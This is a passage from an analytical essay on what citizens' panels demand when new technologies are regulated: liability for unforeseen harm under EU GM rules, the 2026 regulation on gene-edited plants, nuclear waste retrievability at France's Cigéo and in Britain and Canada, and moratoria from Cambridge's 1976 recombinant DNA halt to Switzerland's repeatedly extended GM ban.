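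An unforeseen harm is also hard to claim for under a fault rule, because the victim must show that the company was careless, and a company that could not have known of a danger was not careless. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays whether or not it was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 imposes strict liability, but it includes a defence for a producer who shows that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states could choose to exclude the defence. A new directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the defence as a general rule but gives victims of slow-developing injuries up to 25 years to claim instead of ten.

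The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 makes a company that releases GM organisms pay to repair damage to protected species, habitats, water or land, even if nobody proves the company was at fault. Here too, member states may excuse the company from paying if it complied with its permit or could not have known of the danger. Both laws therefore allow an exception for unforeseeable harms, which are the ones a panel would most want them to cover. A panel that asks only for "liability" may get a law with this exception, so it would do better to ask who pays for a harm that nobody could have predicted.

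### What the EU's 2026 rules keep

The EU is removing some of these conditions for a large group of plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). These techniques, which include gene editing, change a plant's own DNA at chosen points or add genes from plants it could cross with. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the existing GM rules. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants also stay under the existing GM rules.

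The regulation divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of changes. Category 2 covers all the others, including any plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the change.

| Condition | Existing GM rules | Category 2 | Category 1 |
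|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Risk assessment and authorisation | Risk assessment and authorisation | Check that the plant meets the criteria, without a risk assessment |
| Labelling | Seed and food | Seed and food | Seed only |
| Monitoring plan | Required | Required unless the company justifies a waiver | None |
| Length of consent | Up to ten years, renewable | Up to ten years, then normally unlimited | No limit |
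| Environmental liability | Applies | Applies | Applies as it does to conventional plants |

The rules for category 1 plants drop nearly everything the GM panels asked for. A public database will list the plants, and seed bags will be labelled "NGT-1" so that farmers know what they are sowing, but shoppers will not be told when they are eating these plants. Liability will probably be weaker too, because the 2004 directive generally requires proof of fault for conventional plants. Authorities can still take emergency measures against a food or seed that poses a serious risk (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026), but only after someone has noticed the risk.

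The case for dropping the conditions is partly about risk. The regulation treats these plants as equivalent to conventional ones, and nobody monitors new conventional varieties for unforeseen effects. The case is also practical. When an edit produces a DNA sequence that also occurs naturally, no test can tell the edited plant from one that has the sequence naturally, so an inspector could not prove that an unlabelled tomato was edited.

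The practical argument is weaker than it seems, because the EU already labels refined oil on the basis of paperwork, and the seed label shows that a paper trail is possible at least as far as the farm. Extending the trail to the shop would cost more and make cheating easier, especially with imports. The decision to stop at the farm is therefore a judgement that shoppers' choice is not worth that cost. Opponents disagreed, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports their complaint that Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and breeders. If a category 1 plant turned out to be harmful, investigators could find the fields from the seed records but would struggle to find the people who had eaten the crop.

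Under the changed rules for category 2, authorities may waive the monitoring plan based on earlier field trials, the risk assessment and the expected scale of use. This evidence concerns harms that someone has already thought to look for, whereas general surveillance is meant to find harms nobody anticipated. Once a consent becomes unlimited after its first renewal, no later deadline forces a review, although the experience with MON 810 suggests that the deadline was never very reliable.

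The regulation does require the Commission to monitor the effects of the new plants as a group on health, the environment and the economy, and to issue a first report three to seven years after the first plants pass through the system. The Commission must also study whether patents are concentrating the seed market, a worry that several panels shared. Protection is weaker for farmers whose fields pick up patented plants through cross-pollination, who would rely on a voluntary code of conduct under which patent owners could consider not enforcing their rights.

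### How often companies finish the studies they promise

There are too few cases involving GM crops to calculate a success rate, but there are many in medicine. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. As a condition of approval, the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. These are favourable circumstances for monitoring because the question is specific, the patients are known and the trial usually has a comparison group.

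Even so, many studies run late. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 (63%) had full approval, ten (22%) had been withdrawn and seven (15%) were still undecided. Only 20 (43%) had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better, so at least nine received full approval without that evidence, mostly because the FDA accepted other measures, such as the time before a tumour grew.

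A negative result does not always end an approval either. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021) found 18 approved uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had failed on their main measure. Companies voluntarily withdrew 11 and the FDA revoked one, while the other six stayed on the label.

Europe's conditional marketing authorisation works similarly, except that it lasts for one year at a time. The European Medicines Agency counted 30 such authorisations in the scheme's first ten years, up to mid-2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The authorities had revoked none. In 2019, however, a trial of 509 patients found that olaratumab, a drug for soft-tissue cancers, did not extend life, although a much smaller study had suggested it did. The European Commission revoked the drug's authorisation that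 year, less than three years after granting it.

These figures support modest confidence in conditions that continue after approval. Most companies eventually complete the required work, and regulators and companies withdraw some products, but delays are common and unfavourable results do not reliably lead to action. Withdrawing a cancer drug may be harder than withdrawing a crop, since patients may believe the drug is keeping them alive. But a confirmatory trial is designed to answer one clear question, whereas general surveillance of a crop is not. Since the end of 2022, in response to the delays, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval, while the company still has a strong incentive to cooperate.

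### Conditions that never catch anything

A condition can be worth having even if it never detects any harm. It may make a company more careful, settle who is to blame if something goes wrong, or let people refuse a product for their own reasons. Someone who objects to GM food on religious grounds benefits from a label even if the food is safe.

These benefits rest on different parts of the system. Consumers can choose if labels are honest and shops sell an alternative, even when nobody can detect harm. For blame, the 2001 directive requires a company that learns of a new risk to act on it immediately and inform the authorities, so the company cannot later claim that monitoring was someone else's responsibility. But enforcing that duty depends on records, because if nobody can trace the product, there may be no one to hold responsible.

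Deterrence is the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody can observe the accidents that care prevented. It also requires a credible threat. The threat seems to have been weak in Spain, where farmers could skip planting refuges and Monsanto could delay improving its monitoring without anyone halting the crop. Ineffective monitoring can also do harm if people treat a report of no problems as proof of safety and stop looking for them.

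The French biovigilance committee detected no problems because it had almost nothing to monitor. Its mixed membership still led the government to count more kinds of effects as impacts of GM crops. These included losses to neighbouring farms that wanted to stay GM-free, which a toxicologist would have had no reason to measure.

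## What do panels ask for when a step may be impossible to undo?

A farmer can stop sowing a GM crop after one season, even if some of its genes linger in neighbouring fields. Buried nuclear waste is much harder to retrieve. The usual plan is to place it several hundred metres down in stable rock and eventually fill in the tunnels, so that it is safe without anyone looking after it. Some of this waste stays dangerous for around 100,000 years. Plutonium-239, for instance, loses half its radioactivity every 24,000 years, so about 6% remains after 100,000 years.

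No monitoring body will last as long as nuclear waste stays dangerous, so panels on nuclear waste have asked mainly for ways to change course while people are still in charge of the site. Reversibility is the ability to go back on an earlier decision and undo its effects. It includes retrievability, the physical ability to take buried waste out again, but also requires somebody with the authority to order this, the money to pay for it and another place to put the waste. Panels have also asked for staged introduction, which means starting at small scale and deciding before each larger step whether to go ahead.

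### Britain's panel of 1999

In 1997 the British government refused permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, the country's main nuclear site, and was left without a plan for its most dangerous waste. In March 1999 a House of Lords committee proposed putting the waste in a deep repository, where staff could monitor and retrieve it until there was enough confidence in the site to seal the repository.

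The lay panel on radioactive waste, which met two months later, also wanted the waste underground, but in a store that people could monitor and empty, so that future generations could use a better solution if they found one. The Lords committee saw retrievability as a stage before the repository was sealed, whereas the panel set no end date for retrievability. The minister responsible agreed with the panel, but this committed him to little because the government had neither a site nor a design.

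In 2003 the government appointed a committee on radioactive waste, which ran its own citizens' panels. In July 2006 the committee recommended geological disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready. It thought the added risk of leaving a repository open for centuries after the waste was in place outweighed the benefit. Its advice thus met the 1999 panel's wish to have the waste underground, but not its wish for lasting access.

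The panel had also said that Britain should not expand nuclear power until it had dealt with the waste problem. "Dealt with" could mean that the government had a policy, had a site or had put the waste in the ground. In 2008 the government allowed new reactors because it was satisfied that arrangements for their waste would exist. It approved the Hinkley Point C power station in 2016, before anyone had chosen a site for a repository. The condition would have left less room for argument if the panel had asked for a licensed repository first.

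### The French panel of 2014

France chose deep disposal of radioactive waste by law in 2006. The national waste agency, Andra, plans to build the repository, Cigéo, in a layer of clay about 500 metres underground near the village of Bure in eastern France. According to the CNDP's *Bilan du débat public* (2014), the waste meant for Cigéo makes up about 3% of the country's radioactive waste by volume but more than 99% of the radioactivity.

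The CNDP, the national commission for public debate, had to hold a debate on Cigéo before Andra could apply for a permit. The debate opened in May 2013. Protests soon stopped two meetings, with about 100 demonstrators at Bure and around 150 at Bar-le-Duc. Many opponents considered the debate a sham because the 2006 law had already settled on burial. The commission then moved much of the discussion online and added a lay panel.

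Seventeen citizens, chosen from a list drawn up by the polling company Ipsos, met over three weekends from December 2013 to February 2014. Nearly half lived in the two departments that would host the repository. Hermitte, who had helped steer the 1998 French GM conference, was on the steering committee. The panel questioned 26 people at a public hearing on 1 February and presented its opinion two days later.

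In its unanimous opinion, *Avis du panel de citoyens* (Conférence de citoyens, 2014), the French panel started from the fact that the waste existed and somebody would have to manage it whatever happened to nuclear power. Simply refusing would therefore have left the waste in surface stores. (A citizens' jury in South Australia, asked about importing other countries' waste, could refuse and did.) The French panel said it was not opposed to Cigéo in principle, provided that there was time for full-scale tests in real conditions and the results were satisfactory.

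At that point Andra planned to apply in 2015, have its permit in 2018 and open the site in 2025. The panel thought this timetable unrealistic without a full-scale trial. It saw no real urgency to decide, because existing waste would have to cool for at least 60 years before anyone could bury it. Meanwhile Andra could run its tests, researchers could look for alternatives, and the owners of the waste could make the existing stores safer.

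The cooling argument is right about the most radioactive waste, which gives off a lot of heat. It doesn't apply in the same way to intermediate-level waste, which makes up nearly 90% of the volume planned for Cigéo. Much of that waste could go underground sooner. But the panel only needed to argue that a few years of testing would do no great harm. France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, also thought the schedule was too tight.

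The panel members noticed that some witnesses were confusing retrievability with reversibility, and they copied out the safety authority's definitions of both terms. They asked for every package to remain retrievable until operations ended, after about a century. Andra had said otherwise in an answer during the debate. Clay slowly squeezes the disposal cells, the horizontal tunnels that hold the packages, so the panel wanted the tests to show that the cells would keep their shape well enough for machines to remove the packages.

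The panel also wanted a health study of people living nearby to begin before any nuclear installation arrived. It had learned that very few such studies had been done around existing nuclear sites, because nobody had seen the need for them until the plants were running. By then it was too late to record a baseline, as it often is with GM crops. The members also recommended taking samples from local plants and animals. Before any commitment, they wanted an estimate of what a major disaster would cost. They declined to judge the project's overall cost because they lacked the information.

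### How the tests moved behind the permit

Nine days after the panel reported, the CNDP's chair published his own conclusions. He suggested a pilot stage in which Andra would place some packages underground. Andra would have to remove the packages if the pilot failed to show that it could control the risks. He argued that the state should decide whether to continue construction and begin routine operation only after the pilot, and no longer at the permit stage. He said this change would need new legislation.

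Andra's board responded on 5 May by announcing an "industrial pilot phase" at the start of operation (Andra, 2014). Staff would practise first with inactive packages and then with radioactive ones. They would test the equipment, the monitoring, the sealing of cells and tunnels, and the removal of packages. Andra would then write a review and begin routine operation. It postponed the permit from 2018 to about 2020 but kept the opening date of 2025, with the pilot taking up the first years.

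| Proposal | What could happen before the full-scale tests | What would depend on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, February 2014 | Further studies; better surface storage | Support for Cigéo |
| CNDP chair, February 2014 | Enough construction for a pilot | Further construction and routine operation |
| Andra, May 2014 | The permit and initial construction | Routine operation, after a review by Andra |
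| Law of July 2016 | The permit and initial construction | Routine operation, after a parliamentary assessment and a new law |

The panel appears to have wanted the tests done before the state authorised Cigéo, although it did not say so explicitly. It had said that there was no hurry to decide on the project, and had criticised the official authorisation timetable for leaving out a full-scale trial. Andra instead required the tests after the state had authorised Cigéo and construction had begun, so they remained a prior condition only for routine operation.

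Andra had a practical reason for this. Testing a repository in fully real conditions means building part of it and bringing in radioactive waste, and the waste requires a permit. But tests with inactive packages don't, and Andra already had an underground laboratory at Bure. Andra's *Cigéo : toucher du doigt la réalité des alvéoles MA-VL* describes the trial disposal cell it is now building there, the first of its kind for intermediate-level waste. Some of the testing that the panel wanted is therefore taking place before the permit.

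The order of testing and construction matters because stopping becomes more expensive at every step. If a test fails before construction, only the money spent on it is lost, but a failure afterwards also puts at risk the access tunnels, the surface buildings and the jobs that depend on them. The people judging the result will know this, so an unfavourable result would have to be much clearer to stop the project.

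Andra accepted other requests more fully. It adopted the aim of keeping packages removable throughout the operating period of about 100 years, and it decided to bring the railway right into the site, as the panel had recommended. The tests can still reveal a faulty machine if they begin in a pilot after construction, but the health study has to begin before the waste arrives to record a baseline.

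### From the 2016 law to the permit

Under the 2006 law, the government could grant a permit only after Parliament had set the conditions for reversibility. Parliament did so in a new law in July 2016. According to Amblard and Salmon (2026), *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, that law moved the legislature's next vote to the end of the pilot phase, around 2060. A further law would have to authorise final closure, around 2150.

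The law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who had run the 1998 GM conference and by then chaired the parliamentary office for science and technology, said it meant having 100 years in which to stop, continue or change the project. Ronan Dantec, a senator who opposed the bill, thought the definition was vague.

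The law also moved part of the judgement on the pilot from Andra to other bodies. Anccli (2025), the association of local information committees around nuclear sites, notes that Andra's report on the pilot must come with the opinion of the national commission that evaluates waste research. The parliamentary office then assesses the results, and the government presents a bill. This comes close to what the CNDP's chair had proposed. However, the bill's stated purpose is to adapt the conditions for exercising reversibility. Parliament could perhaps use the occasion to stop Cigéo, but the law does not directly require it to decide whether to do so.

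Andra applied for the permit in January 2023, eight years later than the panel had been told. *France's Cigéo repository receives satisfactory safety review* (ANS, 2025) reports that the nuclear safety regulator finished its review in December 2025 and found the file good enough for a public inquiry. The government then brought the inquiry, planned for autumn 2026, forward to 18 May–16 July. Campagne and Morand, whom the CNDP had appointed to oversee public consultation on Cigéo, thought that the acceleration had damaged trust. Their *Rapport final de la concertation continue* (2026) says that some of those involved had wanted more time for the results of current studies to come in first.

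The inquiry received 3,166 contributions, and in August the commission in charge of it gave a favourable opinion with two reservations, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The commission wanted stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and the regular reviews of reversibility, the same two subjects on which the panel had made its own approval conditional. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) stressed in September that the opinion was not a permit. A permit requires a government decree, a stage that Amblard and Salmon thought Cigéo might reach in 2027.

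Amblard and Salmon describe the permit as a framework, under which Andra would still need separate authorisations to run trials with inactive packages and later to bring in radioactive ones. Andra now expects the first radioactive packages around 2050 and the first high-level waste only from 2080, 66 years after the panel reported. The panel has got the time it asked for, though mostly because of delays.

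The pilot has no clear test of success. Campagne and Morand report that many people still cannot tell what it is meant to prove, what its limits are or what criteria will be used to judge it. The next national waste plans are supposed to settle this. The panel contributed to the problem by asking for "satisfactory" results without saying what would be unsatisfactory. Opponents ask how France can begin building before it has the answers, and supporters reply that the pilot exists to provide them. Without agreed criteria, both sides could look at the same results in 2060 and conclude that they were right.

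Amblard and Salmon propose another parliamentary assessment around 2040, before the pilot starts, to examine how reversibility would work in practice. This would restore a chance to decide before any radioactive waste goes underground, although well after construction has begun.

### The safety cost of keeping waste within reach

Engineers object to retrievability because a repository is safest once it is closed. Water moves extremely slowly through the clay, which will hold the waste after closure whether or not anyone remembers it is there. Before closure, safety depends on people monitoring, maintaining and ventilating the site. In some waste packages, radiation breaks down the contents and releases hydrogen, so fans have to keep running to prevent an explosion. Others contain bitumen, which can burn. Amblard and Salmon found general agreement that the operating period is the most dangerous,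 even though the public worries more about the distant future.

Keeping a repository open therefore means giving up some protection by rock and relying on institutions instead. If there were a 5% chance in any one century that war, poverty or neglect would leave the site without competent staff, the risk would be about 40% over ten centuries, and over 1,000 centuries it would be practically certain to happen. IRSN argued similarly against keeping the waste in surface stores permanently, since nobody can guarantee that society will stay vigilant for ever. Campagne and Morand describe how safety experts and citizens' groups together worked out a scenario in which society breaks down and the operators abandon Cigéo before closing it.

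Retrieving waste carries risks, because machines can drop packages and workers can receive radiation. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national evaluation commission, told the parliamentary office that, because of these risks, any decision to retrieve waste would need a justification. Andra likewise says that retrieval should bring some advantage over leaving the waste in place. A right to retrieve waste can still require a reason for doing so, though Amblard and Salmon acknowledge that some people will find such a requirement contrary to the spirit of the law.

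Much of the objection does not apply to the French panel's demand. The panel asked for retrievability until the end of operations, and Cigéo has to stay open that long anyway because Andra would fill it gradually. The extra risk comes only from what retrievability adds, such as the space machines need to grip a package and any delay in sealing full cells. Andra plans to seal cells and tunnels in steps, which limits that delay but makes retrieval harder with each step. The British panel of 1999 set no end date, so its demand is much harder to reconcile with the engineers' advice.

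Early sealing is also safest only if the design is sound. If the cells deform faster than expected, or a batch of packages turns out to be faulty, staff can fix the problem while the repository is still open. Economists call the benefit of having this choice, even if nobody ever uses it, option value.

Panel members also hoped that science might one day make the waste harmless or useful. Pierre-Franck Chevet, a former head of the nuclear safety authority, thought that a new technology might emerge within a century or so. The *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête*, by the Commission d'enquête sur la sureté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires, cites him as considering reversibility indispensable. However, the prospects look poor for much of the waste. In March 2026 an official French committee on alternatives found no realistic replacement for deep disposal. Transmutation, which turns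 long-lived elements into others by bombarding them with neutrons, would work on only a few of the elements and cannot treat waste that is already set in glass. The chance that disposal proves to be a mistake is therefore a better reason to keep the waste retrievable than the hope of a future treatment.

Retrievability on paper may not last, though. In 1999 the French state opened StocaMine, a store for highly toxic but non-radioactive waste in an Alsatian mine, and promised that it would be reversible. A fire ended deliveries in 2002. By the time anyone wanted the waste back, the records were unreliable, the containers had deteriorated and the tunnels were closing in. Amblard and Salmon conclude that Cigéo avoids these mistakes, partly because Andra would dig it for the purpose and not reuse a weakened mine. (Amblard is on leave from the reactor company Framatome while he sits in parliament.)

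StocaMine also shows a limit of the pilot phase. If the pilot lasts from about 2050 to 2060, it can show that robots can remove a package after ten years, but the panel wanted removal to be possible after a century of rust and pressure. The law requires Andra to review reversibility at least every five years. Those reviews would provide stronger evidence of reversibility if Andra had to remove some of its oldest packages each time.

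### Canada's phased plan

Canada involved citizens earlier. In 1998 a federal review panel found that deep disposal of nuclear waste was probably technically safe but lacked public support. A 2002 law then required the nuclear companies to set up a waste management organisation and study the options again. In early 2004 a research institute working for that organisation held day-long discussions in 12 places with 462 randomly selected people. They discussed what mattered to them in handling the waste, before there was any site or design to defend.

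The participants thought the generation that had used the electricity should act now and not pass on the problem. They also wanted later generations to be able to change the plan as knowledge improved. These wishes conflict, because the first favours burial and the second favours waiting. To address both, the organisation proposed Adaptive Phased Management, which the government accepted in June 2007. For about 30 years the waste would stay at the reactors while the organisation looked for a willing host community. It would spend roughly the next 30 years on underground tests and construction, with shallow central storage as an option. Then it would move the waste into a deep repository, monitor it and keep it retrievable until a later generation decided to close the site.

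Experts, Indigenous groups and the nuclear companies also influenced the Canadian plan, so it is uncertain how much of it came from the citizens. But the plan included staged introduction from the start, whereas Andra had to add a pilot to a project that already had a site and an opening date. In November 2024 the Canadian organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to proceed. The plan sets no closure date, so the engineers' objection is stronger in Canada than in France, where Andra intends to seal Cigéo around 2150.

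## When do panels call for a moratorium, and what ends it?

Canada's repository will stay open by default unless a later generation decides to close it. A moratorium also has a default, which depends on how it is supposed to end. A moratorium with an end date lapses on that day unless somebody extends it. One with a release condition continues until somebody meets the condition. If a moratorium has neither, it continues until the authorities decide to lift it, so the people who want the technology have to persuade them to do so.

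Release conditions also differ in how easy it is to tell whether somebody has met them.

- An act, such as passing a law or setting up a regulator: everyone can see whether it has happened.
- A finished study, whatever it finds: this takes money and time, but it does come to an end.
- A particular finding, such as evidence that a crop does not harm bees: it may never come, because the crop may harm bees.
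- A state of knowledge, such as knowing "enough" about the risks: people who disagree about a technology will usually disagree about this too.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. Critics feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Scientists had themselves paused some of these experiments in 1974. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health released safety guidelines for the research, and the Cambridge city council held the first of two crowded hearings. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a creation that "slips beyond control".

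On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt. It covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4, the two highest of four levels of physical containment. Only staff may enter a P3 laboratory, and they wear gloves and handle risky material inside safety cabinets. The air pressure is lower than outside, so air flows in. A P4 laboratory adds airlocks, showers and the treatment of all waste and air.

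Some critics thought the halt too narrow. Science for the People, in *Current Opinion* (1976), objected that experiments at the lower levels went on, although nobody had measured whether they were safer. The group wanted a national halt until there were democratic procedures for such decisions, a new assessment of the dangers, and alternative techniques that did not create new microbes. It would have been hard to tell when the first two conditions had been met. The third would arguably have prolonged the halt until the mid-1980s, when scientists learned to copy genes in a test tube.

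The council also asked for a review board. A letter of 6 August from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members. He appointed residents from different walks of life, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. The board also included a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, so it was not purely lay. Sullivan decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a board of scientists because scientists disagreed about the hazards and most had fixed views.

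Sullivan asked the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to consider whether research at the P3 level "may have any adverse effect on public health". The literal answer had to be yes, because nobody could rule out every adverse effect, but in practice the members worked out which precautions would make the research acceptable. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, far longer than a typical consensus conference. Meanwhile the council extended the halt by three months.

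In January 1977 the eight remaining members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead. *One city's concern*, a newspaper report from the following month, reports that they did so even though they thought neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. Their main conditions were compliance with the federal guidelines and an additional rule that all P3 experiments use bacteria meeting at least the EK-2 standard.

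EK-2 bacteria are a strain of *E. coli* that scientists have weakened so that they can hardly survive outside a laboratory. The federal proposals allowed the spliced DNA to persist in nature from no more than one in 100 million of these bacteria, whether the bacterium survived or passed the DNA to another. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* estimates that someone who accidentally swallowed bacteria at work would probably take in a few hundred or a few thousand. For 1,000 EK-2 bacteria, the chance that the spliced DNA would persist is at most about 1 in 100,000, if the laboratory tests imitate nature well. The rule therefore gave some protection even if the walls, filters and gloves all failed, and even if nobody knew what the spliced gene might do.

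Scientists on both sides respected the board's work. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, was also impressed, but thought the EK-2 rule would have been strict enough for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, replied that the rule added a safeguard with little trouble for researchers. The board had borrowed the idea for it from a University of Michigan study.

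Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by 90 days but got an extension of 30. The extra month delayed MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready, but not Harvard, whose P3 laboratories would not be finished until May or June.

In February the council rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban. All its members, including the mayor, then voted for the board's recommendations. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* explains that the new law banned experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with EK-2 bacteria and set up a five-member committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge also went beyond the federal rules by requiring safety training for workers and seats for laboratory technicians on the institutions' safety committees.

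Cambridge kept regulating recombinant DNA work after the fears about it had faded. Federal officials began to relax their guidelines in 1978, as scientists gained experience with the technique, but Cambridge extended its own law to companies in 1981 and still requires permits for this work. The city became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the laboratories. This does not show that the EK-2 rule was necessary, because cities without it had no such outbreak either. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

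The seven-month halt led to rules that both sides could accept, even though it produced no new measurements of the danger. It did so because the council had given named people a question to answer during that time.

### Panels that wanted a halt themselves

In Cambridge, politicians imposed the halt and the panel helped to end it. Elsewhere, Australia's panel, part of France's and a Swiss panel have called for one themselves. The Swiss panel, on genetic engineering and food, did so in June 1999. *Conférences de consensus et innovation* (Mirenowicz, 2001) quotes its report as favouring "a moratorium on the production and commercialisation" of GM organisms until people knew more about the risks.

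The Swiss members were not hostile to the technology, and they wanted their country to stay competitive in it. But they did not trust company scientists to assess the risks reliably, so they asked the federal government to pay for public research. They wanted the moratorium to last until this research had produced enough knowledge, but they did not specify how much would be enough.

Mirenowicz thinks the choice of subject limited both the French and the Swiss panels on GM food. A Swiss panel on electricity in 1998 first chose a goal, sustainable development, and then compared nuclear, fossil and renewable power as ways to reach it. The GM panels had to judge a single technique and did not compare it with alternatives such as organic farming. When a panel has only one option to consider, slowing that option down is one of the few things it can recommend, which may have made a moratorium more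 attractive.

In Norway the organisers raised the idea of a halt themselves. Bioteknologinemnda announced that the central question of the 2000 follow-up conference would be whether Norway should support a time-limited moratorium on permits to market GM products, at home and internationally. Even a clear yes would be weaker evidence of what citizens want than the Swiss report, because the organisers had already chosen the remedy and decided it should be temporary.

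Two British citizens' juries, with 30 members in total, met in Newcastle and St Albans in 2003. According to *GM moratorium 'should continue'*, a news report on their findings, both wanted the existing halt on commercial GM crops to continue, along with long-term field trials. The jurors worried about wildlife and food safety, and thought only larger farms would benefit.

The panels that wanted a moratorium thought something specific was missing, such as a regulator or independent research. Hardly anyone in their countries depended on the crops yet, so waiting seemed to do little harm. These circumstances do not always lead to a moratorium. The Danish panel of 1999 also worried about weak public authorities but asked for strict regulation instead.

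### Switzerland's five-year halt

On 27 November 2005, six years after the panel recommended a moratorium, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on commercial GM crops and farm animals. But the ban came through a popular initiative, which lets citizens force a national vote on a proposal by collecting signatures.

The moratorium served two purposes. According to the Swiss government's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2021), the initiative's sponsors mainly wanted to let farmers market their produce as GM-free and to respect the views of a public that mostly disliked GM food. The government also wanted to use the time to gather evidence and write rules to protect conventional farms. Research, including field trials, was therefore exempt. Imported GM food also stayed legal if the authorities had approved it, so the moratorium could hardly be about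 the danger of eating it.

A Swiss national research programme ran from 2007 to 2011. TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists* reports that its 30 projects cost about 12 million francs, and that 11 of them studied the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries. The final report was due in 2012, after the moratorium would have expired. The Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”* gives this timing as the reason for requesting three more years, so that the researchers could finish "without political pressure".

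The researchers reported in August 2012 that they had found no harmful effects and that the crops then available offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit. TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians* quotes the conclusion as "no risk of any kind for health or the environment". Eleven projects on three crops cannot establish that much. Parliament extended the moratorium even though the conclusion clearly answered the government's question.

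| Decision | Halt until | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (popular vote) | November 2010 | GM-free farming; public opposition |
| 2010 | November 2013 | Research programme unfinished |
| 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition; GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2022 | December 2025 | Too little data on gene editing; no agreement on rules |
| 2025 | December 2030 | Law on gene-edited plants unfinished |

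Parliament's 2017 decision did the most to remove a way of ending the moratorium. In 2013 Parliament had told the government to write rules for growing GM and conventional crops in the same country. When the government proposed such rules, along with special growing areas for GM crops, Parliament rejected them by a clear margin and deleted the instruction. After that, nobody was responsible for preparing for the moratorium's end.

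In 2022 Parliament asked the government for a draft law on gene-edited plants by mid-2024. The government postponed it to mid-2025 and then to early 2026, partly because it wanted to see what the EU would do. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, 2024) proposed extending the moratorium by two years to allow for the delay. The government wanted five years, and Parliament agreed in June 2025. The moratorium was thus extended because the law wasn't ready, and each extension made the law less urgent.

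BAFU's *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025), the environment office's commentary on a first draft of the law, proposes to exempt gene-edited plants from the halt and keep it only for plants with genes from other species. But the law was still in preparation in June 2026, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, and the halt covers both kinds of plants until the law passes.

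One critic of the moratorium, Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger, called the situation "a complete innovation blockade" in the upper house, as Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering* reports. *Gentech-Moratorium*, a statement by the business federation economiesuisse, describes the continued ban as a bad sign for Switzerland as a place to innovate. The University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* argues for rethinking the moratorium because it is increasingly certain that GM plants are no riskier than conventional ones. The federal expert committee on biosafety also opposed the extension proposed in 2021.

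The halt has wide support, however. Of the 116 organisations and authorities that gave a view in the 2021 consultation, 80% were in favour, including all 25 cantons that replied. The parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the halt had had no noticeable effect on the Swiss economy, though that finding cannot include crops that were never developed because they could not be sold. Parliament has had to vote on the halt five times, and anyone who dislikes the result can campaign against it. The halt is now better understood as a policy of GM-free farming that Parliament renews every few years than as a pause to learn more.

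### The European halt of 1999

On 25 June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg signed a declaration to suspend new authorisations of GM crops in the EU. According to Levidow, they demanded full labelling and traceability and a more transparent, precautionary risk assessment. The French panel had asked for labelling and traceability a year earlier. The Danish panel's advice was also compatible with a halt until strict rules were in place.

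This moratorium worked without a law because enough governments refused to support new crops and the European Commission did not override them. The Commission could have tried to, as it had already approved a GM maize in December 1996 against the wishes of 13 of the 15 member states, according to Marris.

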